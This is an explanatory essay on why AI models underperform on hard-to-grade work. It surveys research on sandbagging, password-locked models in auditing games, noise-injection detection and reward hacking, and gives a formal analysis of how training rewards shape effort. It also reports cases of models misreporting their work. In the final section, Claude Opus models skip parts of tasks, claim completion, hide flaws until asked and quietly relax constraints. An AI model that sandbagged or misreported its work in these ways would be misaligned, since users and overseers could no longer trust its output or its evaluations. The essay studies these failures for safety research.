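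Greenblatt describes the resulting loss of useful work, especially in safety research, as "a specific underelicitation failure (caused by misalignment)". He calls it underelicitation because he thinks the models could do better work than they do. He attributes it to misalignment because he uses "aligned" to mean that a model genuinely tries to do what it is supposed to do, and a model that aims to appear successful doesn't. The model need not aim for a bad result; it may be "trying" hard at something other than what the user asked for.

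A model can therefore be misaligned without sandbagging, or sandbag without being misaligned in Greenblatt's sense. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance initiated by either the AI system or its developers. For example, a company that wanted to avoid regulation could instruct its model to fail a test for dangerous abilities. The model would be following instructions, and the intention to mislead would be the company's.

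### Hiding an ability and failing to develop one

*Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (Stastny and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) divides deliberate underperformance into two kinds. A model hides a latent capability when it does worse at a task than it would if it wanted to succeed. A model fails to live up to its potential when it deliberately avoids learning something its developers want it to learn. In the spam-filter case, a model that notices the mismatched test sets and says nothing is hiding a latent capability. A model that deliberately avoids learning to referee well during training can't find the flaw when it writes the review, even if it wants to.

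Hidden abilities matter most in tests for dangerous capabilities, because the model could later use what it concealed. A model can't misuse an ability it never developed, but developers lose the work that ability would have done. Stastny and Shlegeris give the examples of safety research and of producing the scores and demonstrations that train other models. They also discuss exploration hacking, in which a model tries to prevent reinforcement learning from improving it by avoiding the behaviour that training would reward. They are less worried about this kind of loss, because a model that does not yet know which actions would score well will find it hard to avoid them.

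The same distinction applies when nobody intends the poor performance. A model asked to review a research plan may already have the skill but not use it, or it may lack the skill but be able to learn it with a modest amount of training. Both cases count as underelicitation if the improvement fits within the stated budget.

Stastny and Shlegeris explain that sandbagging is unusual among forms of misalignment because it lowers a model's measured performance. A model that exploits flaws in its reward scores higher than an aligned model would, and one that conceals its aims in order to gain power later usually scores about as well as an aligned model. Since training pushes measured performance up, it should normally work against sandbagging.

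Apparent-success-seeking responds to training in the opposite way. If graders reward reviews that only look thorough, further training will make the model more likely to write them. A developer who mistook this for sandbagging and did more training with the same graders could make the reviews worse while their scores improved.

### Carlsmith's hypothesis about checkable tasks

How far training can overcome sandbagging depends on whether people can check the work. Carlsmith's "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis, mentioned earlier in the dispute over what it means for a model to be capable of a task, is about this dependence and has three conditions and a conclusion.

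With rare exceptions, people can use existing training techniques to get a model to do a task if the model is capable of the task but not wildly superhuman, and if people can check whether it has done the task, even if they could not do it themselves.

Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Carl Shulman. A computer will show a blue banana on its screen only if someone hacks it. The owner doesn't know how to hack the computer, but can see whether the banana has appeared. A model can hack the computer, but wants to do so less than anything else in the world. The hypothesis implies that the owner can probably still train the model to make the banana appear.

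The condition about checking is demanding. One commenter objected that an AI system might create a fake solution more convincing than a real one. Another replied that the task would then not be checkable in Carlsmith's sense, and the first answered that few tasks would meet that standard. However, the checkers can be a large group of experts with plenty of time and help from other AI systems, which would make more tasks checkable.

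If nobody can tell in advance which tasks are the rare exceptions, a model's failure at any particular task could still be sandbagging.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the knowledge, so training only has to get the model to show it. Checking provides the score that training needs. Carlsmith quotes Shulman's comparison with a communist spy on the Manhattan Project. The spy could do good work for the project and keep his loyalties, because his supervisors' praise did not directly rewire his brain. Training changes a model's parameters directly, so a misaligned model may have much more trouble keeping its old motivations.

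The main argument against the hypothesis concerns tasks that people can check but can't perform. For example, a computer's owner can reward a successful hack, but if the model only ever produces failed attempts, there is nothing to reward. The owner also can't demonstrate a success for the model to imitate. One commenter thought that this makes the hypothesis false for reinforcement learning, and compared the model's behavior to avoiding nicotine addiction by never trying nicotine. Another commenter was unsure whether a model that never reveals a secret phrase only it knows is a case of intentional sandbagging or of a difficult search that the model declines to help with.

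Carlsmith reports the reply that a model may be unsure which tasks people can perform, particularly with help from other AI systems. If it deliberately fails at a task people can demonstrate, they can train it on the demonstrations, which might change the motivations it was trying to protect. Sandbagging would then be risky. He points out that this reply relies more on the model's uncertainty than on the power of training. It would also extend to some tasks that people can't check, if the model thinks people might know how to do them. He was unsure whether the hypothesis is true.

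"Sandbagging" normally implies intention, but Carlsmith says the underperformance his hypothesis rules out need not be intentional, since a model might not know that it can do the task. If the hypothesis is true, developers should therefore be able to fix ordinary underelicitation on most checkable tasks too, without first finding out why the model was doing poorly.

The hypothesis makes no prediction about tasks that people can't check. Carlsmith's example is a misaligned model that could produce many good ideas for alignment research but does not want to. If nobody can tell which ideas will work, developers can train the model only to produce ideas that look good to them. The same limit applies to a model with no motive to hold back, because its best ideas don't score higher than the ones that look best. A model that wanted to sandbag wouldn't need to resist training on such tasks, because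 developers couldn't tell its best work from its second best.

The spam-filter review contains both kinds of task. A developer could plant mismatched test sets in a thousand plans and reward every review that finds them, which would probably correct the failure in plans of that type. The question of whether the project is worth doing at all has no planted answer, and under the hypothesis, the model might not give its best judgement on it.

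### Whether evaluators can tell the difference

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators can tell sandbagging models from benign ones. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do worse on certain tests unless a password appeared in the input. The password had to raise the score on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points, which confirmed that the model still had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them distracting habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which they underperformed.

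In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three benign models and concluded that only Cedar, a sandbagging model, was fit for deployment.

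In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on a few correct demonstrations from a stronger model. They caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but they also became less suspicious of Oak and so missed it. They finished with two correct classifications out of five, one fewer than if they had called every model benign.

Two of the false alarms show how the other explanations can be mistaken for sandbagging. One was Yew, a copy of Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to which the red team had added layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that apparent size, so it found Yew's failures suspicious and put the probability of sandbagging at 95%, although Yew could not have done better.

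Baobab, another benign model, scored 49.9% on a set of hard science questions. An AI agent that read its transcripts suggested that the model might be aiming for a score that looked neither weak nor strong. Training on a single correct answer then raised Baobab's accuracy on those questions by 10 points, and the blue team still believed that it was sandbagging. The gain shows that Baobab could improve with very little training, but it doesn't show that the model had been underperforming on purpose.

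Prompts misled the blue team in the same way. Apparently irrelevant prompts sometimes improved benign models at least as much as they improved Cedar, but the team had expected certain prompts, including Bible verses, to help only a sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues add that the blue team probably overstated its confidence because the rules rewarded firm verdicts.

Removing the underperformance was easier than identifying its cause. Training either sandbagging model on one correct demonstration from a test restored its performance on that test, although the researchers showed this for Oak only after the game. They therefore recommend that developers use training to elicit a model's full ability, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

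The game was deliberately difficult, and its results may not apply to models that sandbag for their own reasons. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, so they could do so without writing out reasoning that an evaluator might have noticed. In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. With ten models and one blue team across both games, the study is too small to give reliable error rates.

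It also used only tests with clear correct answers. Taylor and colleagues say that sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended work, such as conceptual research or choosing a research direction. Good demonstrations may not exist for such work, and reinforcement learning needs someone who can judge the results. Without either, developers would have to train on checkable tasks and hope that performance also improves on open-ended ones. Oak sandbagged only on a set of hacking challenges, and training it on other tests did not improve its performance on those challenges.

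Earlier work had raised hopes of a simpler test. In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed adding random noise to a model's parameters. They reasoned that noise should almost never improve a model that is already doing its best, but might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform. They increased the noise in small steps, repeated the process with different random values, and calculated an improvement ratio

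$$\xi = \frac{m}{b}$$

where $b$ is the model's accuracy without noise and $m$ is its highest accuracy at any noise level. In the main experiments, on five models and three multiple-choice tests, the ratio was at most 1.07 for models under normal instructions. For the same models with instructions to do badly, it ranged from 1.18 to 10.29. Tice and colleagues concluded that the method could detect sandbagging reliably, while warning that it might work less well on harder tests or on sandbagging that arose during a model's original training.

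Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the highest ratio, 10.29, means that the model scored below 10% without noise. Random guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so noise could raise the ratio considerably just by turning deliberate errors into guesses, without recovering any hidden knowledge.

When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak after their game, the difference was much smaller. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they performed well, and it varied considerably in both cases. Noise also often improved the models when they had the password. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the method does not distinguish sandbagging from benign underelicitation. The original reasoning has a gap, because an underelicited model is not doing its best either, and noise might improve it for the same reason that an irrelevant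 prompt does.

A different test comes from clinical psychology, where examiners use it to detect patients who exaggerate their symptoms. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score near chance, so a score far below chance suggests that they know the right answers and are avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. A score of 10 would be about 3.5 standard deviations below that average. Unlike a gain from training or noise, such a score is hard to explain by inability or poor elicitation, unless the questions exploit a common misconception.

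But when told to underperform, the small language models in that study favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one of them, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F for about 58% of its answers. A model that picks answers by position can score near chance even if it knows the material and is following an instruction to fail. The test also has no equivalent for the spam-filter review, because a page of criticism has no chance score.

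### Whether "withhold" is a fair word

Saying that a person withholds their best work implies that they can do better, know it, and choose not to. People often say the same of models, but in the spam-filter case the description clearly fits only sandbagging. A model that cannot find the flaw has nothing to withhold, and one that misunderstood the request gave what it thought the researcher wanted.

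*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) warns against reading too much intention into AI behaviour. It compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers too readily attributed human-like abilities to the animals. It also cites Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from the people around it. The paper doesn't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. Its warning applies to the blue team's judgement of Yew, because the team expected a plan and saw evidence of one in Yew's ordinary failures.

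The sandbagging models in the auditing game are harder to classify. They had the ability but reliably failed to show it without the password, so "withhold" describes their behaviour well. The red team intended this underperformance, but it is much less clear whether the models did. Taylor and colleagues say that the models may have had no robust understanding of themselves as underperforming, which would place them "somewhere between benign under-elicited models and coherently scheming models".

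Apparent-success-seeking also falls between underelicitation and deliberate sandbagging. If a model doesn't mention a flaw but describes it as soon as someone asks, as Greenblatt reports of the models he used, the information was available in some sense. Calling this "withholding" is reasonable if it means only that the model gives better information when asked, but misleading if it suggests that the model weighed whether to mention the flaw.

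Sandbagging implies a motive, which leads to a prediction. If a model withholds good reviews for a reason, its reviews should improve when that reason is removed, for example when a good review would no longer help a project the model opposes. If they improve only when the researcher gives clearer instructions or better examples, the supposed motive does not explain the earlier poor reviews, and it is more accurate to say that the researcher had not yet elicited the model's best work.

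## Why rewards that are easy to measure leave judgement undertrained

A model can give less than its best judgement without deliberately holding back. If the scores used in reinforcement learning do not track the quality of its judgement, training will not improve that judgement and may make it worse. The argument that this happens on fuzzy tasks is based on the mathematics of reinforcement learning and an economic theory of how workers divide their time.

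### How a score changes a model

Suppose a model can answer a request $x$ in several ways, and gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The training program scores a sample of answers, then makes each one more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average, or less likely in proportion to how far it falls short. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that rules of this kind adjust a network along the gradient of its expected reward. In symbols,

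$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's score and $\bar r$ is the average score. The last term is the change in the parameters that would make $y$ more likely. Nothing about the answer enters the formula except its probability and its score, so a good argument that earns no extra score gets no extra push.

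The rule becomes simpler if the model chooses from a short list of answers. Each answer then has a logit, a number that sets its probability, and adding 1 to the logit multiplies the answer's odds by about 2.7. One training step changes the logit by

$$\Delta z_y = \eta\, \pi(y)\, \big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

Take the model that reviewed the spam-filter plan, and suppose that it writes a careful review half the time and a polished but shallow one the other half. The grader gives the careful review 7.0 and the shallow one 7.2. The developer also deducts points for length, to save computation, and the careful review loses 0.3. The final scores are 6.7 and 7.2. The push on the careful review's logit is

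$$0.25 \times (6.7 - 7.2) = -0.125$$

times the learning rate, where 0.25 is the product of the two probabilities. Training therefore makes the careful review rarer, although it is the better review. Without the length penalty the push would be only −0.05. To reverse it with the penalty in place, the grader would have to score the careful review more than 0.3 points above the shallow one.

Each training step makes the shallow review more common. The penalty for drifting from a reference model, with weight $\beta$, limits this shift. If the reference model writes the two reviews equally often, the odds of a careful review settle at $e^{-0.5/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained model still writes the careful review 27% of the time, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it does so less than 1% of the time.

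Developers often use a version of this rule called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the quantity that takes the place of $r(y) - \bar r$:

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If every answer in the group gets the same score, the formula would divide by zero, so the program sets all the values to zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the method therefore learns from prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Unit tests produce that mixture when a programming task is neither too easy nor too hard, but a grader who gives every competent strategy memo 7 out of 10 produces identical scores that the model can't learn from.

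Even a grader who ranks the memos correctly may train the model slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives a model's answers very similar scores, both the scores and the true quality rise slowly. A less accurate reward model that spreads its scores out can therefore improve the model faster than a more accurate one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which enlarges small differences but also enlarges the grader's random errors. Four careful and four shallow reviews would get values of +1 and −1 whether their scores differed by 0.5 or 0.005.

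The effect on true quality depends on how scores and quality vary together. Let $q$ be the true quality of an answer. In an idealised version of the rule, where each answer's probability changes by $\eta\,\pi(y)(r(y) - \bar r)$, average quality changes in one step by

$$\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(r, q)$$

The covariance between score and quality is positive if higher-scoring answers tend to be better. It depends only on the answers the model gives now, so a grader who can tell an expert's memo from a beginner's may still be unable to tell which of two memos by the same model is better. If the covariance is zero, training changes average quality only by chance.

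A grader can be partly right. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a score as $r = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha)s$, where $s$ is a feature that raters reward but that has no essential link to quality, such as polish. Substituting this into the covariance gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, q) = \alpha\, \mathrm{Var}(q) + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{Cov}(q, s)$$

If polish and quality are unrelated, quality still rises, but more slowly than under a perfect score. Quality falls only when polish is negatively correlated with it and has enough weight in the score. For example, if both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.5, quality falls when $\alpha$ is below one third.

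The correlation between score and quality can also change during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common pattern in which high scores at first go with real quality, but the model later produces unfamiliar kinds of answers whose scores depend mostly on superficial features. A developer who checked the grader only at the start would miss the change.

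### Measured and judged work on one budget

The two reviews are complete, competing answers. In the original spam-filter request, the checkable error rates and their interpretation are parts of one answer, and the model has to divide its effort between them.

Employers face the same problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but critics worried that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating, which in a language model would count as reward hacking.

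In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. Suppose that the employer can measure only the first task. Whether a bonus for it should be positive depends on the sign of

$$B_1 - B_2\, \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the employer of slightly more effort on each task. $C_{12}$ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ measures how quickly the second task becomes more tiring. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, $C_{12}$ is positive and the best bonus is smaller than it would otherwise be. It can even be zero. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, $C_{12}$ is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus. If $C_{12}$ is zero, and errors in measuring the tasks are independent, the employer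 can set the pay for each task without considering the other.

Their most extreme result concerns home repairs. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Contractors in the model will do some work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide their effort between the two. Under these assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed price. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time, because attention to detail earns nothing.

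A small calculation applies the idea to a language model. Suppose that the model has ten units of effort for each request, such as ten blocks of a thousand tokens of reasoning. It puts $e_1$ units into a part that a program checks and $e_2$ into a part that needs judgement. Both parts matter equally and both have diminishing returns, but the reward gives the judged part only a fifth of its proper weight:

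$$V = \sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2}, \qquad R = \sqrt{e_1} + 0.2\sqrt{e_2}, \qquad e_1 + e_2 = 10$$

The model starts with five units of effort on each part, the split that maximizes true value. Training raises $R$ until a little more effort would add the same reward on either part. This happens when $\sqrt{e_2} = 0.2\sqrt{e_1}$, with about 9.6 units on the measured part and 0.4 on the judged part. The reward rises by 20%, from 2.68 to 3.22, while the true value falls by 17%, from 4.47 to 3.72. A developer who watched only the reward would think the model had improved.

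The result depends on the fixed budget. Developers impose something similar when they penalise length or cap the number of tokens in an attempt. The model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, also limits how long an attempt can be. Greenblatt suggests in a Redwood Research essay that Claude models may have learned to stop work early because training penalised long attempts directly, or because attempts failed when the program cut them off at the context limit.

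A larger budget helps only slowly, because the judged part gets one twenty-sixth of the effort whatever the total. The model would need a budget of 130 units before it again spent five on judgement.

The parts stop competing for effort if there is no limit on the model's total effort and each unit lowers the reward by the same amount. If that amount is 0.1, the model puts 25 units into the measured part and 1 into the judged part, for a true value of 6. It would still put 1 unit into the judged part if the measured part had no reward at all. The judged part gets little effort because its own reward is low, and a higher reward for code does not reduce that effort. If effort did not lower the reward, even the weight of 0.2 would make the model keep improving the judged part for as long as improvement was possible.

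The theory suggests two remedies that don't require better measurement. One is to weaken the reward for the measured part. In the ten-unit example, cutting its weight to 0.2 restores the even split. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) recommended this for some AI systems. Its example was a self-driving car, which a developer can easily reward for arriving quickly but not for accommodating other drivers. However, if total effort is not fixed, a weaker reward would also reduce it.

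The other remedy is to divide the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest. A developer could similarly train the model to run the spam-filter comparison in one request and interpret it in another, with a separate token allowance for each. The code would then no longer use up tokens meant for the interpretation, but the interpretation would still need a grader.

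### The theory applied to language models

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned the multitask model into a general claim about AI training. They divide the quality of an answer into separate aspects, only some of which the evaluation covers. The model has limited effort to spend, and behaves as if aspect $i$ had the weight

$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1 - \lambda) w_i$$

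where $w_i$ is its real importance to the developer and $r_i$ is its weight in the score, which is zero for an aspect that the evaluation misses. The number $\lambda$ describes how far the score drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to an acquired concern for what the developer wants. The ten-unit example is the case where $\lambda = 0.8$, the program gives the measured part its proper weight and nobody grades the judged part at all. The remaining 0.2 is the model's own concern for doing it well. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the model would put two units into judgement instead of 0.4, and the true value would be 4.24, not far below the maximum.

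Wang and Huang prove that the model puts too little effort into the aspects that the evaluation misses, unless $\lambda$ is zero or the evaluation covers everything. The paper's predictions therefore depend on the grader. The model will tend to overdo an aspect that the score gives too much weight, and may neglect one that gets too little, even though it is measured.

"Too little" here means less than under the ideal division of the same effort, not less than before training. A model could therefore satisfy the theorem and still show better judgement after training than before, if training also made its effort more productive.

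The paper also predicts that the problem grows as models use more tools, since each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. In the worst case, two tools give at least 3 aspects of quality and ten tools give at least 55. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of aspects, the share of them it covers shrinks towards zero. But this calculation gives every aspect equal weight. If most interactions between tools hardly matter, an evaluation could miss nearly all of them and still reward good work.

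Wang and Huang reply less convincingly to the objection that a single grader could read the whole answer and give an overall score, without listing every aspect. They say that one number gives only one dimension of feedback and leaves the rest of quality uncontrolled. But in their own model, the developer's true aim is also a single number. If a grader scored the ten-unit example by $\sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2}$, each answer would get one number, and training would keep the even split. The overall score has to give each aspect its proper weight, which is the hard part on fuzzy tasks. The paper reports no experiments.

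Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, borrowed from a neighbouring branch of economics and did run experiments. They compare the model to a firm and the reward model to its regulator. "Rent" is the part of the score that true quality does not justify, with both on a common scale. They measure it as training proceeds with a capture index,

$$CI = 1 - \frac{\Delta q}{\Delta r}$$

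which is 0 if quality rises as much as the score, 1 if the score rises and quality does not, and more than 1 if quality falls. Two larger reward models stood in for true quality. The index ended between 0.41 and 0.66, and quality levelled off without the fall that the ten-unit example would predict. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

The study's most useful result for the theory is that training increased the faults that the reward models rewarded but left a fault that they neither rewarded nor penalised at about the same level. One reward model, built on a Qwen model, gave higher scores to confident invented details than to honest uncertainty, and models trained on it made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in at least 97% of tests. Another, built on a Llama model, gave higher scores to a show of diligence, and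 models trained on it often explained how to look up a fact instead of stating it. Neither reward model distinguished right answers from wrong ones that a user had suggested, and the trained models' tendency to follow such suggestions hardly changed. The trained models had only one to two billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

### Four ways to undertrain judgement

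People often confuse two mechanisms, one in which faults are overlooked and one in which they are rewarded. The argument involves four mechanisms in all, and they need different remedies.

A score gives no signal about judgement when it does not vary with the quality of that judgement. This can happen because the developer did not grade that kind of work, or because the grader gives all competent answers the same mark. The model's judgement then stays roughly where pretraining and fine-tuning left it, unless training on other tasks changes it. Its memos might be bland, but training gives them no special tendency to look better than they are.

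A biased signal rewards the appearance of quality, whether or not the work is good. The biases probably differ from one grader to another. In legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) found that a reward for surface features such as length, citations and legal jargon rose steadily while the true reward stayed flat.

A model can also put effort into the measured parts of a task at the expense of the judged ones. The grader may score the interpretation of the spam-filter result fairly but give that score too little weight, and the effort of writing a page of interpretation leaves less for the code. This can happen only when effort is limited and at least two parts of the task compete for it.

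Unlike reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning doesn't score answers for quality. It trains a model to match the distribution of the demonstrators' answers. If their memos range from 4 to 8 out of 10 and average 6, a model that matched them perfectly would also average 6, even if it had learned enough in pretraining to write a 9. It would still write an occasional 8, and reinforcement learning could make those more common, but only with a grader who recognises them.

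| Mechanism | As training continues | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Judgement stays about the same | A score that varies with quality, or some good examples |
| Biased signal | Ratings rise, but careful experts see little gain or a decline | A grader without the bias |
| Effort drawn off | Judged parts get thinner as measured parts improve | More room to work, or a separate request for the judged part |
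| Imitation | Quality levels off near the demonstrators' average | Better demonstrators |

Developers can use these differences to tell which mechanism is at work. Suppose they train one model to run the spam-filter comparison and interpret it, and another only to interpret results somebody else produced. If competition for effort is the main problem, the second model should write better interpretations. If the grader is biased, both models should write the same kind of impressive but weak interpretation. Relaxing the length limit would help with competition for effort, but with a biased grader it might only add more impressive sentences.

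Changing the graders is another way to test for the cause. If the cause is a biased signal, the faults should change with the graders' tastes, as they did for Wang and colleagues. If the cause is imitation, the faults will stay the same until the developer changes the demonstrators or adds reinforcement learning.

The mechanisms can also work together. In the example of the two reviews, the grader's bias accounts for 0.2 of the half-point difference and the length penalty for the other 0.3. A score can both improve judgement and distort it. One possible example comes from Greenblatt, who had heard from some people that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less than Anthropic's models do but is less competent on loosely specified tasks. He suspects that Anthropic's models had more training on work that is difficult to grade, which made them better at it and also more inclined to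 game the grader. This would fit a score that rewards both quality and the appearance of quality. However, the comparison is second-hand, and the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

Greenblatt considers poor grading of hard-to-check tasks the main cause of the behaviour he calls apparent-success-seeking. He is less sure that better grading would remove it. Some training tasks may reward the appearance of success because of how they are structured, and the behaviour could spread from those tasks to others.

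The four mechanisms concern what training failed to teach or reinforce. None of them establishes underelicitation on its own, because that also requires that a modest amount of further work would bring out better performance. Such work could plausibly improve reviews of research plans, since pretraining data contain many critiques by competent scientists. It is less likely to help with skills that people learn through years of private trial and error and seldom write down. A model that never had useful feedback on such a skill may lack it, in which case a better prompt would make little difference.

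### Whether trying hard is a single habit

One objection is that models do not learn a separate level of effort for each kind of work. Training on mathematics and code rewards models for checking their steps, noticing contradictions and persisting after a failure. If these habits carry over to work that requires judgement, such as writing a strategy memo, rewards for measurable work would improve judgement too. The two kinds of work would then be complements, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms.

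The ten-unit example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each unit of effort on the measured part also does the work of 0.3 units on the judged part. The true value becomes

$$V = \sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2 + 0.3e_1}$$

and the reward changes in the same way, with the second term still at a fifth of its weight. Training now moves all ten units to the measured part. Yet the true value rises, from 4.79 at the even split to 4.89, close to the maximum of 4.93. With these formulas, training helps overall once the carry-over exceeds about 25%. Wang and Huang acknowledge that carry-over weakens their result, and argue that some underinvestment remains as long as it is imperfect. They are right about this example too, since the best split gives the judged part 1.6 units of its own. But the loss has become too small to worry about.

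The objection therefore holds only if both kinds of work share much of the same skill. This seems more likely for finding an error in an argument than for deciding which research question is worth asking, because mathematics gives constant practice at finding errors and very little at choosing questions.

It also depends on the model not learning which parts of a task earn a reward. If training doesn't penalize longer work, the model has no reason to make the distinction, and a general habit of thoroughness should do well everywhere. With a length penalty, a model that saves its effort for the graded parts will score higher than one that is thorough throughout. The model would still need cues to tell which parts are graded, but training tasks may provide them. For example, a folder of test files is a sign that a program will check the code. Greenblatt suspects that something like this has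 happened, and that models may be "lazy" on the parts of a task that a program could not grade during training.

Effort does seem to be partly general, extending to fuzzy work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that all seven models tested wrote better essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures when told how important it was to perform well. But this improvement counts against the stronger claim that training has already made models try hard at everything, because the instruction would then have made little difference.

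### Whether human feedback already covers fuzzy work

The other objection is that developers train models on people's preferences as well as on automatic checks. This is enough for some fuzzy work, as it was for Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries. The objection holds wherever people rate the better of the model's actual answers higher, by enough to outweigh everything else in the reward.

On harder work, a small bias in raters' choices can be enough to make training favour the worse answer. Suppose that the scores of 7.0 and 7.2 for the two reviews came from a reward model trained on people's choices. Under the usual formula, a difference of 0.2 means that 55% of raters chose the shallow review and 45% the careful one. Without a length penalty, and with $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model would write the shallow review 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning turns the raters' near-even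 split into a strong preference because it trains the model towards the higher score, even when the margin is small. With the length penalty of 0.3, more than 57% of raters would have to choose the careful review before training favoured it.

Human feedback must also have enough influence on the final model. When a training run also uses automatic rewards and doesn't rescale the scores, the tasks whose scores vary most change the model most. A coding task that the model solves half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Memos that all score between 0.68 and 0.72 have a standard deviation of at most 0.02, so the coding task has at least 25 times as much influence. Rescaling the scores or collecting more ratings can correct that imbalance, but neither changes which review the raters prefer.

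Raters might change their preference if they each had more time, or a list of the plan's flaws to check the reviews against. The objection holds on this kind of task only if enough raters would change their minds when they read more carefully, and developers would pay for that reading often enough to train on it.

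## What has been observed in current models

If graders reward work that only looks careful, the models they train should produce work that looks better than it is, especially where checking takes time. Greenblatt described this behaviour in an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, after working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. His account is detailed but reflects one person's experience. Several controlled studies now examine some of the same behaviour, and a study of fiction comes closest to measuring an elicitation gap on a fuzzy task.

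### One user's experience with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Greenblatt gave the models large, loosely specified jobs and often let them run for long periods without supervision. Opus 4.5 regularly left out parts of these jobs and then reported that it had finished. It often listed many completed items, sometimes with check marks, and played down the missing parts or didn't mention them. In one small research project, he asked it to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" and then test some variations. The reversal curse is the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions about "B is A". Opus 4.5 skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so. The missing parts were usually the harder ones, or ones where a reader couldn't immediately tell whether the work was complete.

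The models also left serious flaws unmentioned until Greenblatt asked about them. In one case, a model built a set of questions meant to take several steps to answer, but the questions in the first version included the result of a middle step. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it named the problem immediately. Another time, he asked a model to merge several attempts at raising a score and to explain how they differed. One attempt had raised its score by blatant cheating, but the model did not clearly point this out until he asked. By then he had wasted time having it merge and tune the results.

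When a task had difficult constraints, the models very often relaxed them, sometimes without saying so. Solving the easier problem was usually worthless, and fairly obviously so. Greenblatt almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done part of a job badly.

His most detailed example is a refactoring task, which means reorganising existing code. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a Python program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while waiting for a slow step, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model wrote a plan that listed the changes and called for testing them. It then added asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones by default. It added none of the interruption points and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the model called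 this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.

Greenblatt spot-checked the program and found that it didn't work. He asked the model how the program now worked, and its answer left out the missing parts. It said it had not converted the program only when he asked whether it actually had. He then told it to remove the old functions and use asynchronous code everywhere. It did part of this, again without saying the job was incomplete, and he had to prompt it several more times to check its work. He suspects the existing tests were part of the reason, because they called the old functions. Training may have penalised the model for editing tests or making them fail, and moving the tests to the new functions would have made it more obvious whether those functions worked.

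The case shows what happened to the parts of a programming job that the existing tests did not cover. It is only partly fuzzy, because anyone could search the code for the old functions.

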